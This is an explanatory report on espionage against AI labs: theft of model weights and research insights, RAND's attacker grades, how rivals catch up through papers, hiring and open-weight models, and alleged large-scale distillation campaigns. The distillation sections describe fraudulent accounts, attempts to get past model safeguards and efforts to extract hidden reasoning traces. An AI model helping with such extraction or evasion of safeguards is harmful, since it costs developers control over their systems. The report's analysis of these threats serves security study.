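# Espionage and theft of model weights when rivals can no longer catch up by lawful means

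## What could a rival learn or steal from an AI lab?

The best-known target for theft is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. A thief may also go after the unpublished research behind them. Companies that trail the leaders can also catch up lawfully by reading the leaders' papers, hiring their staff, building on models that others give away and, more controversially, training their own models on the answers of better ones. If these methods help less than they used to, theft may look more attractive to a rival firm or a state. The leading developers have begun to use their own models for parts of their research, so a thief who took the weights might gain some of the victim's research capacity as well as its product.

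### What a lab owns

An AI lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company that trains models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research organisation RAND, lists a lab's three main inputs as computing power, data and algorithms. Training starts with an architecture, a fixed structure full of adjustable numbers. Computers repeatedly run the training data through it and make small changes to the numbers until the model predicts well. The final numbers are the weights.

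*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) called the weights a lab's "crown jewels" because they bring together everything the lab has spent on chips, data and methods. The study cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the estimated cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), or about 750 words. These figures are more than two years old, but the gap between them explains why weights attract thieves, who would pay only the running cost. A thief would also need chips and knowledge of the model's architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights. The lab could not restrict or monitor the use of the stolen copy.

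Chips are physical, so a spy cannot copy them. Much training data comes from public sources or commercial sellers, which a rival can often use too. It is harder to contain what the staff know, such as which settings make a large training run fail or which promising ideas did not work.

Research outputs are a lab's unpublished code, training recipes, experiment records and findings. RAND uses a narrower term, algorithmic insight, for a technique or know-how that materially improves AI systems. Some insights concern training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Others apply after a model's main training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to adjust its behaviour. Others make a finished model cheaper to run or better at answering. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude weights, raw data and general knowledge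 that is already public from the term.

### One large file, many small secrets

Weights are large files that a lab can keep in a few well-guarded places. RAND's 2024 study estimated that the largest models took up terabytes and would grow. A lab can more easily notice or block the transfer of that much data. Most users need only the model's answers, so a lab can also keep the weights behind an interface that does not permit copying.

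Research outputs are much harder to protect. They are spread across laptops, shared documents, chat channels and people's memories, and the important ones can be tiny. Experts at a RAND workshop in May 2025 said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism (part of the design behind most current language models) could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

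In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) estimated that a spy would have to move about 2 terabytes a month to steal a leading model, but only 1 kilobyte a month, roughly a long paragraph of text, to steal a useful share of a lab's newest secrets. Dean described the difference as around a million-fold, though the two figures imply a ratio of about two billion. Dean also guessed that around 1,000 employees had fairly broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. These are a forecaster's estimates, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the direction of the comparison agrees with RAND's.

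Once stolen weights are running, the thief can use or adapt the model without doing any research of its own. A stolen training recipe, however, produces a model only when someone with chips, data and capable engineers carries it out. Economists call the skill and equipment an organisation needs to use outside knowledge its absorptive capacity. A thief without it may have to sell the recipe to someone who has it.

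If a thief can train its own models, a stolen insight can stay useful to it for longer than a stolen model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an adversary that obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it. The adversary would have had no model to deploy, but it could have used the technique to make every later model of its own more usable. The two kinds of theft overlap a little, because a thief who holds the weights can sometimes work out part of the method that produced them.

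### How rivals learn without breaking in

A catch-up channel is a way to learn from a leading lab without breaking in or taking its files. The simplest is reading published papers, which describe methods that any competent team can try to reproduce. The transformer spread through the whole field this way. Hiring a lab's researchers brings in skill and judgement that its papers don't contain. A follower can also download an open-weight model, one whose weights are available to anyone, and study and adapt it without paying for the original training. Another channel is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The follower asks a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

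Whether distillation belongs on this list is disputed. RAND's 2024 study included it in a table of ways to attack model weights, alongside wiretaps and bribes. The 2026 study describes it as a way to make models cheaper to run. Both descriptions can be right because the same method serves both purposes. A lab can distil its own large model into a small one without taking anything from anyone, but a rival that distils the lab's model through a customer account may obtain part of what the weights would have given it, even though the weights file never leaves the lab.

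The line between learning and stealing is also unclear in hiring. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat an insider who passes secrets to an outsider as an attacker, even if the lab gave that person access. They also added former employees to RAND's list of attack routes, and the experts they consulted thought this route feasible even for the weakest class of adversary. From outside, a hire looks the same whether the firm wants the researcher's general ability, which is a lawful way to catch up, or last month's training recipe, which is a secret.

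### Models at work inside the lab

A product model is one that a lab builds mainly to sell or offer to outside users. Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model inside the company, before or without releasing it. Anthropic described the scale of its internal use in a post on 17 September 2026. Much of that use involves AI agents, which are running copies of a model that carry out tasks with software tools. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. Some of them may well run on models that Anthropic also sells, so the figure measures internal use, not the number of secret models.

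An automated researcher is a model, with its tools, that does a substantial part of a lab's AI research, with or without human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states the company's aim of building one safely. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that OpenAI announced in the same post that it had reached an earlier stage, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have the full automated researcher by March 2028. For now, people decide what needs doing and the agents take on bounded pieces of it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

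Whether a model counts as an automated researcher is a question of degree. Anthropic rates its research tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4, called "Leads", the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, as Raj explains. By Anthropic's own count, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 Georgetown University workshop, uses a much looser term, "AI R&D automation", for any use of AI that accelerates progress in the field. That definition would include a coding assistant that saves an engineer an hour, even though the assistant would not be an automated researcher.

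Such a system blurs the contrast between weights and research outputs. Its core is a weights file, which a thief can copy whole and run to produce new research. Followers otherwise have to learn such research piece by piece or work it out for themselves.

### RAND's five grades of attacker

How safe a lab's secrets are depends on who is trying to take them. RAND's 2024 study sorted attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same definitions in 2026.

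| Grade | Typical operation | Team | Duration | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and industrial spies; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
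| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The grades describe operations, so one country can appear in more than one row. The top cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only their handful of highest-priority operations. The budgets understate the resources available to a state because they cover only the specific operation. A large intelligence service can also reuse infrastructure, access and tools it already has.

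Insiders don't fit the table well. A disgruntled senior researcher doesn't have $1 million or a team of ten, but does have a working password. RAND put insiders in OC3 because defending robustly against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate, even though the measures only partly overlap.

Security levels are numbered to match the grades, so a level 3 system can likely thwart OC3. RAND keeps separate scales for weights (weight security levels, WSL1 to WSL5) and for algorithmic insights (insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5). A lab may reasonably aim for a different level on each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that pursues WSL4 for its weights and stays at ISL2 for its insights because it thinks the weights are more likely to be targeted.

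### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting more theft, and for guarding against it, runs as follows.

1. The catch-up channels carry less. Followers get less of what they need from papers, new hires, open-weight models and distillation than they once did.
2. Theft therefore gains in relative value. A follower weighs what it can learn lawfully against what it could steal, and when the lawful part shrinks, stealing looks better by comparison, even if the stolen goods are no more useful than before.
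3. A stolen automated researcher pays more than a stolen product model. The product gives the thief today's capabilities, whereas the researcher also helps to build tomorrow's.
4. Labs therefore need stronger security, including for models that they use only inside the company.

The third step depends on two quantities. The research boost, *b*, is the extra research speed that an automated researcher gives its owner, so *b* = 2 means three times the unaided speed. The usable share, *s*, is the fraction of that boost a thief can get with its own chips, tools and staff, which are probably worse than the owner's. The thief's research then runs at 1 + *sb* times its unaided speed. With *b* = 2 and *s* = 0.5, that speed doubles, but with *s* near zero it barely increases.

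The steps do not all depend on one another. If the third is right and the boost is large, an automated researcher would be worth stealing even if every lab still published everything it could. The second step is weaker than it may sound, because theft could gain in relative value without becoming more common. A follower that loses its lawful routes could spend more on its own research, accept a wider gap, or find that the labs that stopped publishing had also become harder to steal from.

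## Are papers, departures and open models carrying less?

### Papers

Among the lawful ways to catch up, papers are the easiest to check, because a lab either publishes its methods or doesn't. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) relays that researchers there often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

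Some of the research DeepMind withheld would have taught a rival very little. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, it included work in which Google's models did badly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind responded at the time by saying it remained committed to publishing. All of these accounts come from one newspaper report that relied on current and former staff. They are decent evidence of a policy at one lab but little evidence about the others.

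The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a broader measure. Academics score the developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) put the average at 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the average as 41.

Part of that fall comes from changes to the index. The team added new indicators, made several old ones stricter and scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney (14 each). The other nine companies average about 50. If those nine averaged close to 58 in 2024, the newcomers account for roughly half of the drop, and the rest comes from stricter indicators and a real increase in secrecy, in unknown proportions.

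Individual companies' scores are more useful than the average. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and the French developer Mistral 37. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, which a rival would want to know. But Stanford CRFM also found that Anthropic had climbed from fifth to second since 2023 among the six companies scored in all three years, and that the overall average was still four points above its 2023 level.

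Papers across the wider field have become more useful. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They estimate that the share of papers another team could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%, but the estimate relies on success rates from an earlier attempt to replicate only 22 papers. Their data also end before the DeepMind embargo and mix the leading labs' papers with thousands from universities. A follower may well learn more from the average paper than it did ten years ago, but less from the few labs whose papers it most wants to read.

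Followers can also make substantial progress with little public information. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs produced their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power. Once rivals know that something works, they can focus their effort on it.

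A lab that learns of a rival's innovation still has to pay for its own experiments and training. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that understood an innovation on the day of its release would need perhaps three more months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy the answers. A lab that stops publishing papers but keeps selling the resulting product still reveals that its method works. If it used the product only in-house, it would hide both the method and the proof that it works.

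### People who leave

Staff movement shows no sign of stopping. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at 10 companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Slower hiring can also lower that ratio, so it does not show whether departures rose. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

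Some of the people who left were very senior. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's move. In August Google's long-time chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three colleagues left to start a company.

Staff moving between leading labs does not help a lab that has fallen behind. Meta is a better test of whether hiring can, because it was trying to catch up and went on what Epoch AI calls a "big hiring spree" for its new Superintelligence Labs. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many standard tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released a month earlier, scored 157.7. Meta also spends enormous sums on chips, so nobody knows how much of this result came from the people it hired, but a lab that was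 behind could clearly still hire if it had the money.

Chinese labs probably learned little from researchers leaving American labs to begin with. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and notes that the great majority of Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

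Apart from the threat of a trade-secret suit, a lab's main tool against departures is the non-compete clause. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reported that DeepMind was using such clauses to bar some staff, especially those working on Gemini, from joining rivals for months after they quit. Some senior researchers faced a full year of "garden leave", in which the company pays a person not to work elsewhere. After a year, a leaver's knowledge of particular experiments is out of date, but they keep their skill and judgement. The clauses also did not stop people from leaving, since the exits of June and August 2026 came more than a year after these reports.

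### What one leaver knows

Each researcher who leaves may take less knowledge to a rival in future, even if just as many leave. A researcher who runs experiments personally remembers which ones failed and has some idea why. When AI agents run them, more of that detail is in logs that the researcher may never read. A rival can't hire the agents away. Unlike with its staff, the lab can monitor everything the agents write and erase their memories at the end of a task.

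Automation could also make it easier to compartmentalize a lab's work so that each person sees only one part. Compartments normally slow research down because people waste time on problems that another team has already solved. An AI assistant with wider access than its user could check what the other team found and pass on only what the user needs. In the extreme case, a handful of people would direct thousands of AI agents, and most of the company's employees would not know how far the work had progressed.

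Automating research would also make some departing employees more valuable to rivals. If ten people direct work that used to take 500, each of them probably understands more of the whole programme than anyone did before. Agents can also summarise a month of other teams' experiments for anyone with permission to ask, so if a lab automates its research without restricting access, its employees could know more than their predecessors did. How much they know depends at least as much on the lab's access rules as on its agents.

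Nobody appears to have measured this. A good test would measure how much rivals improve after hiring from a leading lab, and whether that improvement shrinks as the lab hands more work to agents. Hiring figures suggest that labs still depend heavily on people. Nolan gives annual growth in research and engineering staff of roughly 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for every one it lost.

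### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are the best measured of the channels. Epoch AI compares them with closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, across many subjects. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking skills. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assesses individual models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, adds a separate cyber estimate from October 2026.

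| Measured by | Period or open-weight model | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | About 6 months |
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
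| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (2026) | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI based its 2026 figure on the lag of open-weight models on each day from 1 January to 28 May. It took the best open-weight model available that day, found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better, and counted the time since then as the lag. The average was four months. To test for significance, Epoch recalculated every score many times from random resamples of the test results, and treated an open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of those recalculations. This rule is lenient, and the lag grows to six months if the open model's central estimate has to be strictly higher.

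For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening. In index points, the gap grew from about 7 to 8, and the 90% confidence interval for the later figure runs from 7 to 11, which includes the earlier figure. The earlier figure is also an average over almost three years, while the later one covers only five months.

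AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. In the second, the model had to attack simulated networks from start to finish without help. On one network, where the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks, and they have no active defenders.

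AISI's comparison suggests that open models' lag behind closed models in cyber capabilities shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI's later figure is slightly longer, but it comes from different tests and a newer model, so the difference doesn't show that the lag is growing again. AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

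Public tests probably overstate the abilities of open models, whose developers seem to tune them harder to questions everyone can see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and suggested that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. By that estimate, a four-month gap would be closer to eight months. Private tests may overstate the gap, however, because the people who run them often reach open models through outside hosting companies, which may run the models badly.

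How far China appears to trail depends heavily on the test, as results for Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, show. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. But when AISI and CAISI jointly tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit flaws in the Chrome browser, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

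All of these figures measure how closely followers have kept up, whether through open models or other means. The strongest open-weight models come from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which are followers themselves. The leaders release some weights, but not their best. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 on the index, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later and kept closed, scored 150.0. The four-month lag therefore reflects everything the followers did to keep up, including reading, hiring, distilling, buying chips and doing their own research. If the channels were closing and nothing else had changed, the lag should have grown. It has barely changed, although followers may be spending more to make up for poorer access.

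Open models could still become scarce, because the companies that release them can change their minds. In 2024 Meta's chief executive published an essay in favour of open models. In 2026 Meta offered Muse Spark only through its own interface, though it said that open versions would come eventually. Epoch AI also sees signs that Alibaba is moving towards closed releases, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) asks who will keep paying to train models that anyone can take. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, thinks that Chinese industrial policy may supply the money, but admits that this is partly speculation.

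### Released models and internal ones

Outside testers mostly compare open models with closed models that are on sale, but a follower considering theft would need to know how far it trails the best model inside the leading lab.

The measured lag between released models and open ones leaves out the time a lab uses a model privately before releasing it. If open models trail released ones by four months, and the lab had its model running for three months before release, followers are seven months behind what the lab is using. Labs don't routinely publish the delay before release, and a change in it can make the measured lag misleading. If the lab lengthens the delay from three months to five while followers stay seven months behind the internal model, the measured lag drops from four months to two. Followers then seem to be catching up, though they are as far behind as before.

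The comparison leaves out models that labs never release. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the true gap because leading labs do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. Its data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as "unreleased", with no index score. Muse Spark is less restricted, since customers can use the model but can't download its weights.

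One withheld system does not establish a trend, but a lab whose model speeds up its own research has a reason to keep that model from rivals, who could otherwise use it for their research or distil it. Epoch AI expects labs with the most chips to gain more from such models over the next few years because they can run more copies. This could widen their lead over other labs even if those labs kept the same share of the world's chips. But labs also need revenue, investors and recruits, and a model that nobody outside has seen doesn't help them get any of these. A lab could partly solve this by selling a weaker model and keeping the stronger one to itself.

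### Which channels have narrowed

Of the three channels, only disclosure by the labs has measurably shrunk. DeepMind's embargo on publishing research is documented, and OpenAI, Meta and Mistral scored lower for openness in 2025 than in 2024. Stricter scoring explains some of that drop, and nobody has counted the useful papers that went unpublished. People still move between labs in large numbers, though some DeepMind staff have to wait before they can. Open models' overall lag behind closed ones has grown by about a month, which is within the margin of error, and their lag on AISI's cyber tests has shrunk.

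The changes most likely to push a follower towards theft are still predictions. AI agents may come to hold much of the knowledge that departing employees used to take with them, but no measurements support this so far. Labs may also keep their strongest models internal for longer, though there are few public examples. A follower considering theft in 2026 could still read papers, hire people leaving other labs and download open models much as it could a year earlier.

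## How far can rivals still catch up by distillation?

Distillation is the way of catching up that American labs and the US government are trying hardest to block. A follower can distill a closed model without hiring anyone or obtaining the weights, as long as the lab sells access to the model. Distillation doesn't work on a model that the lab uses only in-house, because the follower can't query it.

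### How a model learns from another's answers

The follower starts with its own model, which has already been through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model picks up general abilities from huge amounts of data. Distillation mostly comes later, in post-training, which refines how the model does particular tasks. The follower collects questions on subjects where its model is weak and sends them to a stronger model (the teacher). It throws out the bad answers, for example by running any code to see whether it works, and trains its own model (the student) on the rest. The student predicts each answer one token at a time, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's next token more likely. After enough examples, the student answers new questions of the same kind much as the teacher would.

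Epoch AI points out that "distillation" originally meant training a student model on the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token, which also shows which other tokens were nearly as likely. A paying customer normally gets only the finished text, which carries less information.

The dataset used for distillation can be small. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model, producing 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

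Many recent models write out a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they answer, and a student model can learn much more from the trace than from the answer alone. The answer to a hard maths problem may be a single number, which gives the student almost no idea how to solve the next one. The trace contains the steps, including false starts and checks. According to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, these traces are the main target of distillation campaigns. The teacher learned to produce them through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a great many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A rival that obtains good traces gets the successful attempts without having to run all the failed ones.

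OpenAI therefore does not show customers its reasoning models' full chains of thought. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI disrupted an effort to extract this hidden reasoning and linked part of the effort to people associated with Moonshot.

### What a student picks up

In the clearest public example of distillation, DeepSeek used its own reasoning model, R1, to teach several smaller Qwen models. It trained them on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compared the scores on AIME and MATH, which are competition maths tests, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

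| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Parameters are a model's weights, and the active ones are those it uses for any one token. The student with 7 billion parameters loses fewer than 5 points on MATH but more than 22 on each of the other two tests. MATH is the easiest of the three for these models, which explains some of the difference. But OpenAI's "mini" models, which the company distilled from larger ones, also tend to do worse when a task depends on recalling a lot of facts. A small student can learn a method from worked examples more easily than it can store all the facts its teacher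 stores.

Size is less of a problem for the leading Chinese developers, whose own models are now very large. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters in total. But these developers face other limits, because a student model learns mainly from the questions somebody thought to ask, so it may score well on familiar tests and do worse on other tasks. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that reasoning well across many kinds of task typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own trial and error. A follower still has to build the practice tasks and pay for that training.

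The researchers in Shanghai also warned against relying too much on distillation. They thought it could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by the companies that make the teacher models.

### What the labs and the US government allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) put the total at more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax and Moonshot account for nearly all of that traffic, though DeepSeek is the best known of the three. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* gives more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax and more than 3.4 million for Moonshot. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its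 traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Epoch AI estimates that 10 million exchanges could have given MiniMax 100 billion tokens, about 25 times what DeepSeek needed to teach the Qwen models. The estimate assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, which is a guess, but even a tenth of that would have given MiniMax more than DeepSeek needed. Lambert thought 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

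The White House took up the accusation on 23 April in a memo to the heads of federal agencies. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. He wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and tried to get around the models' safeguards. He named no Chinese models and accepted that legitimate distillation has a place in AI development. The Decoder adds that the government planned to share intelligence with American companies and look for ways to act against those responsible. According to the memo, the copies matched the originals only on select benchmarks.

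The most detailed accusation came on 8 September from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said that Moonshot used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and took "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) relays a similar allegation that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

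The agencies went further and judged distillation to be the core of these firms' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale doesn't show how much of the firms' progress came from the data, only how badly they wanted it. DeepSeek's R1 used a few billion tokens to improve models already pretrained on trillions.

Some of the dates in the advisory are also puzzling. NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Perhaps the agencies had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. The labs' own reports still support the claim that the campaigns took place, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with the claims about which teacher contributed to which student.

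### How much of the catch-up it explains

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese labs. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the labs' operations called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to The Straits Times. All three spoke anonymously, and each side had an interest in its answer.

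Kimi K3 became the test case when Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of using Fable to build it, through an internal platform for distilling American models. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that a screenshot circulated in which K3 introduced itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude. That text could have come from the public web, which contains a lot of it, and the evidence doesn't show how much it contributed to K3's abilities.

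Moonshot denied that distillation was behind the gains and credited changes to the model's architecture, VOA reports. In July, before the three agencies published their advisory, outside researchers in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence for the US claim, and some highlighted K3's technical innovations. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the advisory, according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*.

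A good test would be to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, but only the accused firms could do this for their own models. Epoch AI instead asked whether distillation could plausibly close the gap. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai's other name) combined. If a technique helps both sides equally, the ratio between them doesn't change. It can close the gap only if it helps labs with little computing power much more than those with plenty.

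By that standard, two of the three ways to catch up do badly. Labs with few chips can try to out-invent the leaders, and DeepSeek has produced notable algorithms, but testing ideas takes a lot of computing power and richer labs can run more experiments. Labs with few chips can also copy the leaders' innovations, but the leaders learn from them too, by reading their papers and hiring their staff. One study that Epoch AI cites found that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2 to 3%. That benefit is hardly enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

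Distillation does more to close the gap because the leader has no stronger model to query. Epoch AI guesses that it lets a follower get close to the leaders' broad abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. If it cut the requirement to a quarter, a tenfold disadvantage in computing power would shrink to two and a half times. The evidence for this guess is patchy. It includes the R1 scores and Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Olmo 3's training involved other improvements, so Epoch AI treats that figure as an upper bound on the saving from distillation. The saving can be much larger for a single skill. On MATH, the Qwen students matched models that had needed roughly hundreds of times more pretraining, while on GPQA the saving was several-fold.

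Moonshot's expectations suggest that chips matter more than distillation. Its major releases come about six months apart, and people familiar with the company told Reuters that losing all its overseas computing power could stretch that gap to a year or more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that blocking distillation would affect some Chinese labs sooner than losing access to chips would, because it would disrupt the post-training of intermediate releases. Losing access to chips would disrupt the big pretraining runs that flagship models need.

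### Theft, breach of terms or ordinary practice

American officials often call unauthorised distillation theft. In July, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese firms whose covert distillation would "cross the line into IP theft". He also raised the possibility of adding them to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them. By mid-October the government had not added any of them over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

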